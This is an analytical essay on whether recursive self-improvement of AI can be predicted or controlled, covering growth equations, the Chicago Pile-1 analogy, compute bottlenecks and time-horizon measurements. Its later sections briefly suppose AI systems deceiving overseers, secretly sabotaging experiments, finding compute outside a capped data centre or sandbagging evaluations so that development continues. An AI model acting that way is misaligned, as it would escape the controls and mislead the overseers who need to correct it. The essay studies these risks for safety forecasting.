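# Predicting and controlling self-improving AI: the scientific tools that exist and what they lack

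## The claim, and what a scientific tool would have to do

In recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. For about half a century it was a thought experiment. By 2026 AI models were writing much of the code that goes into their successors, and several start-ups had made RSI their stated purpose.

Many researchers say that no principled method can yet predict where this process leads or keep it under control. If they are right, a company could start a chain of successors with no reliable way to predict how quickly they would improve, what they would be like, or whether anyone could still correct them. The claim is hard to assess as people usually state it, because they mean different things by RSI and because "no principled method" can mean that nobody has found one or that nobody ever will.

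### How the loop works

A round of improvement starts with a proposed change to an AI system, such as a new training technique, faster code or better practice problems. A person or an AI then implements the change and tests the new version against the old one. If the new version does better, the developers adopt it, and it takes part in the next round.

Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a small version of the loop. The company gives each of its new Claude models some code that trains a small AI, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. This includes every step of the loop, but it isn't recursive, because only the training code gets faster and Claude itself doesn't change. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's definition, which *ReSI* (2026)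 adopts for a study of safety improvement, also requires each new version to be better at improving the versions after it. AIDE², a research agent described in *ReSI*, comes closer to this, because each accepted rewrite of the agent becomes the agent that the next round edits.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of how AI might develop beyond human level, describes three routes to self-improvement, the last two of which can operate without any program editing its own source code. First, AI can produce better code and designs for the next generation, including better chips. Second, it can produce better data. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by learning from its own searches, while its basic design stayed fixed. Third, groups of AI agents can divide up their work, save resources by specialising,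 and use what they save for more agents and further specialisation.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) treats recursive self-improvement as a property of a whole research and development system, including its human researchers, laboratories, computers and testing procedures. This seems the right unit for a forecast, because even a brilliant proposal from an AI can't improve the next model while it is waiting to be tested.

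*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and sorts them partly by what happens to the standard of success. In "bounded self-refinement", a system improves against a fixed, external test. In open-ended RSI, the system also changes the test or the mechanism that produces the improvements. Nearly all the papers study the bounded kind, so most published experiments concern a more limited process than the one people worry about. Chen and colleagues also point out that outsiders see only what the leading companies choose to publish about their practice.

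### Three grades of RSI

Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press report, found that AI companies disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement (RSI). Some use the term whenever AI helps improve models, others only when AI does all the work by itself. RSI in the broader sense is not new. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the reporters that for years people have used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next.

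Separating three grades is useful, and a scale in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) makes them somewhat more precise. The research group listed more than sixty tasks that make up AI research and rated each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI works from start to finish with little or no human involvement.

At the lowest grade, AI speeds up parts of a task or does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and puts the pieces together (2 or 3 on the scale). At the middle grade, AI completes most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result (4). At the highest grade, full RSI, AI designs, trains and tests its successor without human direction. This would require a 5 on every task essential to the loop.

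A company can be at different grades for different tasks. In September 2026 Anthropic put Claude at the middle grade, which it calls "leading", for 26% of its model research and development. Epoch AI warns that nobody knows which tasks AI must take over before an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development so much that years of AI progress happen in months or less. Some tasks may disappear instead. For example, AIs doing research may never need to write each other memos if they can communicate in other ways.

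The top of the scale is also unclear. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) asks whether it still counts as RSI if people supply more hardware or approve each step, but the AI does everything else. Requiring approval formally keeps a human in charge, but Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist and game theorist, doubts that the approval would mean much. He compares the approver to a judge deciding on bail who sees that an opaque program has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program in a familiar setting, people will find it even harder to overrule a superhuman AI that vouches for a more capable successor.

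### Sixty years of the same worry

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Suppose a machine far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of these activities, the machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

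Good's argument gives a reason to expect each machine to design a better one, but no reason to expect the improvements to stay large. If each improvement is half the size of the one before, the machines' ability levels off. Good did not estimate the size of these improvements or describe what the later machines would be like. He said the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", but he relied on the machine to supply the method of control and offered none himself.

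More than fifty years later, Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, made a similar point at the end of a short discussion of RSI in his book *Human Compatible*. In the passage Conitzer quotes, Russell writes that researchers are only beginning to learn how to analyse even the simplest real decision-making systems, let alone machines that could design their own successors. Conitzer, writing in November 2026, is not sure that the simple systems have become much easier to analyse since.

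His own claim is more basic, that "we do not even have clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes." He reached this view partly through an event that FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, organised in October 2026. Over two sessions, his working group filled a spreadsheet with concrete conditions under which going ahead with RSI would make sense. Some members wanted fewer security holes in the world's software first. Others wanted a deep understanding of how to make advanced AI good for humanity, or an assurance that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

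Conitzer thinks the conditions varied so widely because the members had different outcomes in mind. RSI might fizzle out. If it takes off, he distinguishes three levels of outcome:

- At the first level, RSI produces a supercharged version of current AI. It hacks systems and proves theorems with far more ease, but it hardly acts outside the digital world except through connections that already exist.
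- At the second level, AI acts directly in the physical world. It might run robot factories and build new ones. People can still follow its reasoning.
- At the third level, AI thinks in concepts that people cannot grasp. It could not usefully ask for our opinion even if it wanted to, much as nobody can ask a dog whether the family should move to Japan or to Turkey.

The choice of safeguards depends on the level. Better cybersecurity is a sensible preparation for the first level but looks nearly irrelevant to the third. Conitzer does not know how anyone would argue that the second level is likely and the third is not. His account is limited evidence because it describes one working group, whose members were sceptical of RSI from the start, but it does show that people who work on the subject did not share a view of the outcome.

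Genewein and colleagues, who work at a company that builds frontier AI, hold a compatible view. They call the dynamics of RSI "poorly understood" and note that there is no historical precedent to which a forecaster could fit a model. Capabilities could explode, taper off fairly soon, or follow any path in between.

Anthropic sketches three futures that roughly match the three grades. In the first, progress stalls near today's level. In the second, AI does most of the work while people set directions and judge results. In the third, AI builds its own successors. Anthropic is "least certain" how alignment would fare in this third future. (Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend.) Models might discover solutions that people have missed. Or the rare misbehaviour of present models might compound as they build their successors, growing more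 frequent and less understood until people lose control. Anthropic adds that people may be unable to build the tools that would show which of the two is happening.

In this passage, Anthropic admits a gap in its own knowledge, which makes it less likely that the company had an unpublished solution in June 2026. Some readers still treat warnings from AI companies as advertising, and a company about to sell shares deserves some suspicion. Staff at rival laboratories do not seem to have a solution either. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter that more than a thousand employees of the main Western AI companies issued a statement asking for an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, which suggests that they do not think they have those tools already.

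Others think this framing is exaggerated. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, convened experts in July 2025 to discuss automating AI research. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, some observers regard the use of AI in research as a "mundane extension" of existing software tools. This view has some merit. Programmers have long used compilers, the programs that translate code for a machine, to build better compilers, and this has not set off runaway improvement. If AI research tools are similar, ordinary trend-tracking should be enough, and the lack of a special theory matters little.

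But the mundane view is also a prediction about where the loop leads, and it needs as much support as the alarming one. CSET found that the two camps disagree because they make different assumptions about how AI research works. New data may not settle the disagreement, since each camp can interpret the same figures to fit its own view. The workshop concluded that an intelligence explosion may be hard either to detect or to rule out in advance, so the mundane view could be right, but nobody can rely on it yet.

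### Three questions and two readings

The claim runs together three questions:

1. How fast does improvement run? Each round might bring larger gains than the last, or smaller ones.
2. What are the resulting systems like? This covers their abilities, their goals and how they behave when nobody is checking.
3. Can people still correct them? Correction requires that people notice a fault, understand it well enough to fix it, and have the power to do so in time.

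Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Even a perfect forecast of speed would leave open whether the tenth successor still does what its developers intended. Whether improvement is slow or fast, it could end in a system that deceives its overseers or in one that helps them. The answers do interact, since faster improvement leaves less time for correction. Conitzer's levels concern the second question, but because people cannot correct what they cannot understand, his third level also bears directly on the last one.

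The claim also has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is that no adequate method exists today. We can test this by examining what each candidate method can do, and a single adequate one would refute it. The strong reading is that no adequate method is possible. A series of failed candidates can't establish this, because the next one might succeed. It needs an argument about all possible methods, such as an impossibility proof, which would cover only the cases that meet its assumptions.

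Most of the people quoted above hold the weak reading. Conitzer wants clarity about the outcomes before anyone starts RSI, which suggests he thinks such clarity is attainable. Genewein and colleagues suggest looking for "recursive improvement scaling laws", formulas that would predict from early data when a self-improving system will plateau and at what level. Anthropic comes closer to the strong reading when it mentions tools that people may be unable to build, but it raises this only as a possibility. Conitzer's third level is also closer to the strong reading, because if an AI's concepts really lie beyond human understanding, any method that depends on people judging its decisions fails in principle.

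### What a principled method looks like: Chicago Pile-1

A principled method derives its answer from stated, testable assumptions, and its users know where and how far they can trust it. The first nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1, is a useful example. Like self-improving AI, it was an untried, self-amplifying process that could have gone out of control, and its builders started it in the middle of a city.

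When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. The reaction dies out if the factor is below 1, holds steady at 1, and grows if it is above 1. In the autumn of 1942, Enrico Fermi's team stacked graphite bricks and lumps of uranium in layers under the stands of a Chicago sports field. As the pile grew, a smaller share of neutrons escaped through its surface, so the factor rose.

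The team had estimates before it started building. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account by Smyth, reports that experiments on smaller stacks had given factors of 1.07 for the arrangement with uranium metal and 1.04 and 1.03 for the two main arrangements with uranium oxide. These figures were for a pile of infinite size, so the physicists corrected them for the neutrons that a finite pile loses and calculated how large the pile had to be.

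*Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) describes how the team also took measurements as they built the pile. Each night they left indium foil near its centre, and in the morning they measured the foil's radioactivity. They then divided the square of the pile's effective radius by that reading. Theory implied that the result would fall to zero when the reproduction factor reached 1. It was 390 at layer 15, 149 at layer 36 and 9.5 at layer 54. Between layers 51 and 54 it fell by about 5 per layer, which puts zero just short of layer 56. The team stopped at layer 57, where the reproduction factor was about 1.0006 with every neutron absorber removed.

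At that value the intensity doubled roughly once a minute, slowly enough for a person to control the reaction by hand. Most neutrons appear the instant a nucleus splits, but a small percentage come later, as the fragments decay. The pile's surplus over 1 was smaller than this delayed share, so the reaction could not grow without the late neutrons, and their delay slowed its growth. With a control strip one centimetre from the balance point, doubling took about four hours. Cadmium absorbs neutrons, and any one of the pile's cadmium strips was enough to shut the reaction down.

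The pile reached the critical point at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates had called for, and Fermi concluded that the factors from the earlier experiments were probably too low by 0.003 or 0.004. That error was at least five times the surplus of 0.0006 on which the pile ran, and it was dangerous because the reaction could start sooner than the calculation implied. The team needed the nightly readings to catch it. In the meantime, cadmium strips kept the pile safe. The team put them in well before the critical layer and took them out only for a daily check. On the day of the first run, the physicist Norman Hilberry stood by with an axe to cut the rope of an emergency control rod. He later recalled feeling silly and said "We all knew the scientific work would be all right," in remarks reprinted by Argonne National Laboratory.

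A principled method can be wrong in the third decimal place. The physicists in Chicago knew which number determined the outcome and could measure it before the reaction became self-sustaining. They also had a way to find their errors and a control whose effect they had checked.

RSI is harder in at least one respect, because each round changes the systems that carry out the next. A neutron in the hundredth generation is the same kind of thing as a neutron in the first, so Fermi didn't have to work out what later generations would be like. A tool for RSI could be much cruder than Fermi's and still be very useful. Even reliably telling whether a given company's loop is speeding up or dying down would be a large advance.

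In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) express the problem of control as the capabilities of AI systems minus society's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them. They acknowledge that neither quantity has an agreed measure, so nobody can calculate the difference. The formula is a way of organising questions and, as they say, does not provide a safety threshold.

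Burtsev offers the closest parallel to the multiplication factor. His "recursive reproduction number" is

R = χa / σ

Here a is how strongly better AI research ability raises the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and reaches a working successor, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. As in the pile, the threshold is 1. Above it, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next, and below it they fade. The time needed to produce a successor limits how fast they can grow, roughly as delayed neutrons do in the pile.

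Burtsev has no measurement equivalent to the foil readings in Chicago. Existing tests measure parts of the loop, but he notes that they do not yet show how much an improvement in AI research ability raises the productivity of the AI development that follows. He presents his numerical scenarios as illustrations of what different assumptions imply and assigns them no probabilities. In Chicago, the foil reading rose from 42 counts a minute at layer 15 to 12,400 at layer 54, so the team had ample warning before the multiplication factor reached 1. In Burtsev's model, a research system can cross the threshold before any acceleration becomes visible, and rapid progress can occur without a crossing. The pace of AI progress therefore cannot prove whether the loop has become self-sustaining.

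## Growth models: predicting how fast AI would improve itself

Most forecasts of the pace of recursive self-improvement (RSI) start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research drives economic growth. Applied to AI software, the equation gives a clear condition for whether improvement speeds up or dies down, but the condition depends on two exponents that nobody has measured well.

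### The growth equation

The equation is

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is software efficiency, or how much a developer gets out of a fixed amount of computing power (compute). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. By that measure, A rose 700-fold. The left-hand side is the speed at which A rises, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher.

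The exponent λ accounts for crowding. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number raises the speed by only about 41%, because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When β is above 0, a team of constant size achieves smaller and smaller percentage gains.

AI changes L. Suppose that AI can do all the research as well as people can, and that the developer's stock of compute, C, stays fixed. Each gain in efficiency then lets the developer run more AI researchers on the same machines, so L = C · A. Putting this into the equation gives

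dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β), which rises with A whenever λ exceeds β. In that case the growing workforce more than makes up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, derive the same condition and express it as a ratio, the returns to research effort:

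r = λ / β

Progress accelerates if the returns to research effort, r, are above 1, fades if they are below 1, and continues at a steady percentage rate if they are exactly 1. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord instead uses r for the growth exponent, 1+λ−β. Both quantities cross 1 at the same point, but elsewhere they differ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, for instance, the returns to research effort are 1.5 and the growth exponent is 1.2.

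Each time A doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last:

| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.87 | Endless doublings fit into 7.7 times the length of the first |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.11 | 0.97 | Endless doublings fit into 29 times the length of the first |
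| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 1.04 | Progress fades |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.07 | Progress fades |

The top row comes from the sum 1 + 0.87 + 0.87² + ..., which is about 7.7. If the first doubling took a year, A would pass every finite value in less than eight years. Physical limits would prevent this, but the curve could still describe much of the growth well.

The two middle rows differ by only 0.1 in β, but one describes an explosion and the other a gradual slowdown. They would look similar at the start, when the third doubling would take 93% as long as the first in one case and 107% in the other, a difference that ordinary noise in the data could hide. Fermi's team in Chicago had an error of a few thousandths in their multiplication factor, whereas even the digit before the decimal point is uncertain for r.

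### Estimates of r

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards) and language models. They used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort and compared its growth with earlier estimates of the growth in software efficiency. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above the threshold. The other two intervals, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values both below and above it.

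Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, turned these estimates into a timetable that starts at full automation. They averaged the exponents across the three areas, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, based on recent estimates of how fast better software reduces the compute needed for training. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The timetable assumes that r keeps its value and that no other bottleneck appears.

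The timetable is less certain than the condition r > 1. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, which is the opposite of a crowding penalty, and Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic. They hope that the ratio of the two exponents is about right even though the data cannot determine either one. But the ratio determines only whether growth accelerates, and how fast it accelerates depends on the difference, λ−β. If r stays at 1.39 but λ is 0.6, then β is 0.43, and the tenfold speed-up takes about three years instead of a year and a half. With λ at 1.40, the model also has A becoming infinite after about 19 months, soon after the tenfold speed-up.

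Paper counts are a poor measure of research effort. For example, language models rely on "residual connections", a technique that draws heavily on research in computer vision, so a count of language papers misses part of the work behind them. Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure based on OpenAI's compute and staff from 2022 to 2025. Compute grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff 2.3-fold and software efficiency threefold. If compute gets two thirds of the weight, r is about 0.96, this time just below the threshold of 1. This measure leaves out research at universities, where staff and compute probably grew more slowly, so the true value may be higher.

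The estimates may also be too high, because they come from years in which compute grew rapidly, and some software improvements only pay off at large scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings fairly small gains unless developers train with a lot of compute. If compute stopped growing, as the growth equation assumes, some of the apparent software progress might stop too. Chan and colleagues point to omissions that would instead make the estimates of r too low. Most estimates ignore improvements that developers make after the main training run, and one brilliant researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

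Even with better data, some doubt would remain, because economists tested the equation under conditions very different from those automation would create. Research inputs in their data grew by a few percent a year, but after full automation they could grow by orders of magnitude within a few years.

### Compute, data, human tasks and waiting

The growth equation accounts for diminishing returns through β and λ, but it leaves out several other factors that could slow progress. The most studied of these is the compute needed for experiments. AI researchers have to test their ideas, and if tests use a lot of compute, adding more researchers may only lengthen the wait to run them.

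*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) studies how far extra thinking can replace extra experiments, described by σ, the elasticity of substitution. When σ is above 1, better choice and design of experiments can make up for a shortage of compute, and the condition for acceleration is still λ > β. When σ is below 1, a fixed supply of compute caps the research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Growth then accelerates only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. But then a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

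Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in this period, and a stronger shift from staff to compute in response implies a higher σ. They estimated it at 2.58, well above 1. They then repeated the analysis on the assumption that useful experiments must be nearly as large as the biggest current models, which makes each experiment more expensive as models grow. This estimate was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ were 0, adding AI researchers without adding large experiments would achieve nothing.

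The same data set thus supports opposite forecasts, and the choice between them depends on how large an experiment must be before its result can be trusted at full scale. The data are also limited. Whitfill and Wu had no series for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. Assuming the wrong constant ratio would not distort the estimates of σ, but if the ratio changed over the years, both estimates could be wrong, the second one badly.

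Ho and Whitfill work out an intermediate case, in which σ equals 1. Extra labour still helps when compute is fixed, but only in proportion to labour's share of the research effort, which they put at about one third. This divides their estimates of r by three, which brings them all below 1.

Progress could still be fast with limited compute. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a case with σ of about 0.83, where compute eventually halts the acceleration. Even in this case, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would raise the pace of software progress about 30-fold.

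Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues report that internet data is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers have reduced their dependence on it by having models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that pass a check. AI research also offers some quick feedback, because an AI agent can change a training method and measure the result. Feedback in biology is slower and more expensive. If most of what researchers count as software progress actually comes from better data, a purely software-driven explosion becomes less likely, unless AI can also produce that data.

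The third friction is work that only people can do. If this work takes up 10% of research time and people keep doing it at the same pace, research can speed up at most tenfold, even if AI does everything else instantly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this kind of bottleneck and separates efficiency gains, which let the same chips do more AI research, from capability gains, which shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. In the example, reducing the human share to 5% would raise the limit to twentyfold, while efficiency gains would leave it unchanged. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes the bottleneck. They know of no data on which tasks will be hard to automate.

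Finally, some research takes time no matter how many researchers work on it. A training run can last three months or more. Developers can shorten the wait by improving an existing model after its main training or by making training more efficient, but there is no direct evidence of how much either approach can shorten it. The growth equation omits these delays. In it, a gain in A adds researchers at once, and any number of them can work in parallel, so infinitely many would finish their work immediately.

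### Generation time and vertical asymptotes

Ord examined what happens when a model does include the waiting. He starts with the vertical asymptote, a date at which a growth curve reaches infinity. In the standard equation, any growth faster than exponential has an asymptote. Ord shows that this results from the equation's form, which always makes the speed of progress a power of A.

Suppose instead that dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any positive function. Climbing a small step dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), and adding up all the steps from the starting level A₀ gives the time needed to reach infinity:

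t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If the total time A takes to reach infinity is finite, its growth curve has a vertical asymptote at t*. For example, if A starts at 1 and grows at the rate f(A) = A², the total time is 1. If f(A) = A, which gives ordinary exponential growth, the total time is infinite, so A never reaches infinity.

If dA/dt = A log A, A grows far faster than exponentially but doesn't become infinite in finite time, because the integral of 1/(A log A) diverges as A goes to infinity. This could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of their number, because they benefit slightly from each other's work. Starting from 2, A reaches 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three.

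In equations of this type such cases are rare, but they become normal once the model includes generation time, the time it takes to get from one system to its working successor. If a generation takes three months, only forty fit into ten years. Each adds a finite amount to A, so A is still finite after ten years, however much each generation improves on the last. The same holds if generations get shorter but never shorter than some minimum, even a minute.

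Ord proves that growth has an asymptote only if infinitely many generations fit into a finite time and A grows without limit over them. Generation times that approach zero are not enough, because if the nth generation takes 1/n years, the total time is still infinite. In 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a case that does produce an asymptote, in which AI systems take over the work of improving computer chips. They double computing speed in two years. Running twice as fast, they achieve the next doubling in one year and the one after that in six months. If this pattern continues, they complete infinitely many doublings by the end of the fourth year.

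Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it more plausible that progress would start at the pace of human research and accelerate as AI shortens each generation. It would then settle at a much faster but steady percentage rate when the generation time reaches its minimum, and level off when the software nears some ceiling.

By the ninth doubling in the timetable of Chan and colleagues, software quality would have to double in about two weeks, much less time than a current training run takes. That could happen if each run brought several doublings at once, or if most improvements needed no new run. Otherwise the acceleration would stall before it reached tenfold.

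Ruling out an asymptote does not make RSI safe. If AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else about the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress. Ord also concludes that returns over any finite stretch can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless the forecaster already knows the form of f, because the integral runs over all future values of A. For example, monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would produce no asymptote if the pattern continued, even though it looks like the start of an explosion. Measured returns are still evidence about what comes next, but weaker evidence than the standard equation makes them seem.

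### How strong is the loop now?

The models above mostly describe what would happen after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists and AI researchers, tried to measure the loop as it was in the first half of 2026. They ask whether AI would speed up its own progress even if nobody added staff or compute, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. In their simplest calibration this happens if three numbers multiply to more than 1:

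- the return to research, which is the same ratio as r;
- the increase in research effort that comes from one more point of AI capability;
- the number of capability points that come from more efficient software.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They set the return to research at 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to triple each year. The third number is about 6.5, based on the historical relation between the index and training compute. The second number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on the index than Claude Opus 4.7, so it would have had to make research at least 15% more productive.

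The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more, and Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain in productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of 9% per point. The fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining. They also think the gain per point has been rising.

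This is the most useful of the growth models, because a company could measure each link. But the margin between 9% and 15% is less secure than it looks. The paper lists estimates of algorithmic progress from 1.5-fold a year, for small training runs, to 10-fold. Estimates below 3-fold would raise the threshold, but at 10-fold, with research inputs still tripling, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%. If the engineers' report was right, the loop would then already have been self-sustaining. Two of the researchers behind the paper call the calibration "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier AI, and say that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The various estimates are also not independent checks on each other, because Parker Whitfill co-wrote this paper and both earlier studies of r and σ.

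A product above 1 might not stay there. Suppose that training has two necessary parts and AI can speed up only one of them. As that part gets faster, the other takes up nearly all the time, and further gains in the first hardly matter. Some parts also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls. AI might also get rapidly better at the tasks that improve AI, such as optimising code, but only slowly better at work whose quality is hard to check.

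Companies could narrow the uncertainty by publishing what they know. The largest gap is how much of their research spending goes on running AI systems that do research, on which Cunningham and colleagues found no public data. Ho and Whitfill also want experiments, such as randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing what they achieve. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a post on the forum LessWrong, near-term experiments would probably not resolve the uncertainty, because AI that cannot automate every step of AI research will have diminishing returns to research, whether or not AI that could would have them too.

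### Adding controls to the equation

None of these models has a term for what a developer or government might do to slow the process. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, add one:

dI/dt = F(I, x, u)

I is capability, and x is resources such as compute, data, energy and capital. The control input, u, is anything operators or regulators can set, such as a cap on a data centre's power, a limit on its throughput, or an evaluation a system must pass before development continues.

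Their theorems use the same integral as Ord's. To find conditions that rule out an asymptote, they assume that the speed of progress is at most the product of two factors: Φ(I), the feedback from capability I to further improvement, and a ceiling set by physical resources. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so a data centre with a given power supply can process only so many bits per second. Bandwidth and memory impose similar limits. If the ceiling stays finite and Φ(I) grows at most in proportion to I, capability cannot reach infinity in a finite time.

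The guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Suppose that Φ(I) is I². Under a power cap, progress can still run at a constant times I², which has an asymptote, so the cap only delays it. The theorem rules out an asymptote only for feedback that could not have produced one under constant resources. Even then, it permits exponential growth, which can be dangerously fast. The ceiling also assumes a fixed maximum for the capability gained per bit processed, which AI would be trying to raise in a software-driven explosion.

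Jafari and colleagues propose a running test of whether feedback is strong enough for an explosion. It measures the percentage change in the speed of progress for each one percent increase in capability. Ord's discussion of chess programs suggests that the result depends on the choice of scale, although Jafari and colleagues say that it does not depend on how one scales the underlying test losses. The programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line, which gives a value of 0 on this test. But Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, and the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially, which gives a value of 1. This change of scale alters the test result, although it does not affect whether a curve has an asymptote. An automatic shutdown based on the test would therefore trip at different times depending on the scale its designers chose.

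The framework also assumes that controls work as intended. The physicists in Chicago could check in advance that cadmium absorbed enough neutrons. There is no comparable check here for an AI that finds compute outside the capped data centre or deliberately does badly on an evaluation so that development continues.

### What the equations leave out

In most of these models, rising efficiency means more AI researchers rather than better ones. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and notes that there is still no model of an actual intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. In one set of tests, AI systems produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. If expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's, OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers,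 give or take a factor of ten. But large numbers don't make up for a lack of ability. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would have little effect on the world. To account for ability, Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

A perfect measure of ability would still not show what the systems want or do, and their behaviour could distort the forecast of speed. The equation counts all AI labour as sincere research effort. If AI systems doing research secretly sabotaged some of their experiments, A would rise more slowly, and a forecaster who fitted the equation to the company's records would wrongly conclude that ideas were getting harder to find.

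## Measuring how much AI research is done by AI

Growth models need numbers that have to be measured, such as how much AI adds to research effort. Researchers can also forecast without a growth model by measuring something, such as the share of a company's research that AI leads, then fitting a curve to the measurements and extending it. Such a forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve, and it assumes that future work will resemble the work already measured.

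### Time horizons

The best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a skilled human would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, most of which involve software, and has the model attempt them all. It then fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which gives the model's chance of success at each task length.

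In March 2025, the best time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons double about every 3.6 months.

CSET's workshop report suggests that AI will probably have to complete tasks that take several months reliably before it can automate most AI research. Two months of full-time work is about 340 hours, or 3.7 doublings from 27 hours. If this trend continues at 3.6 months per doubling, AI could complete two-month tasks around the end of 2027, but with only 50% reliability. At seven months per doubling, the rate of a few years ago, it would take until about the start of 2029.

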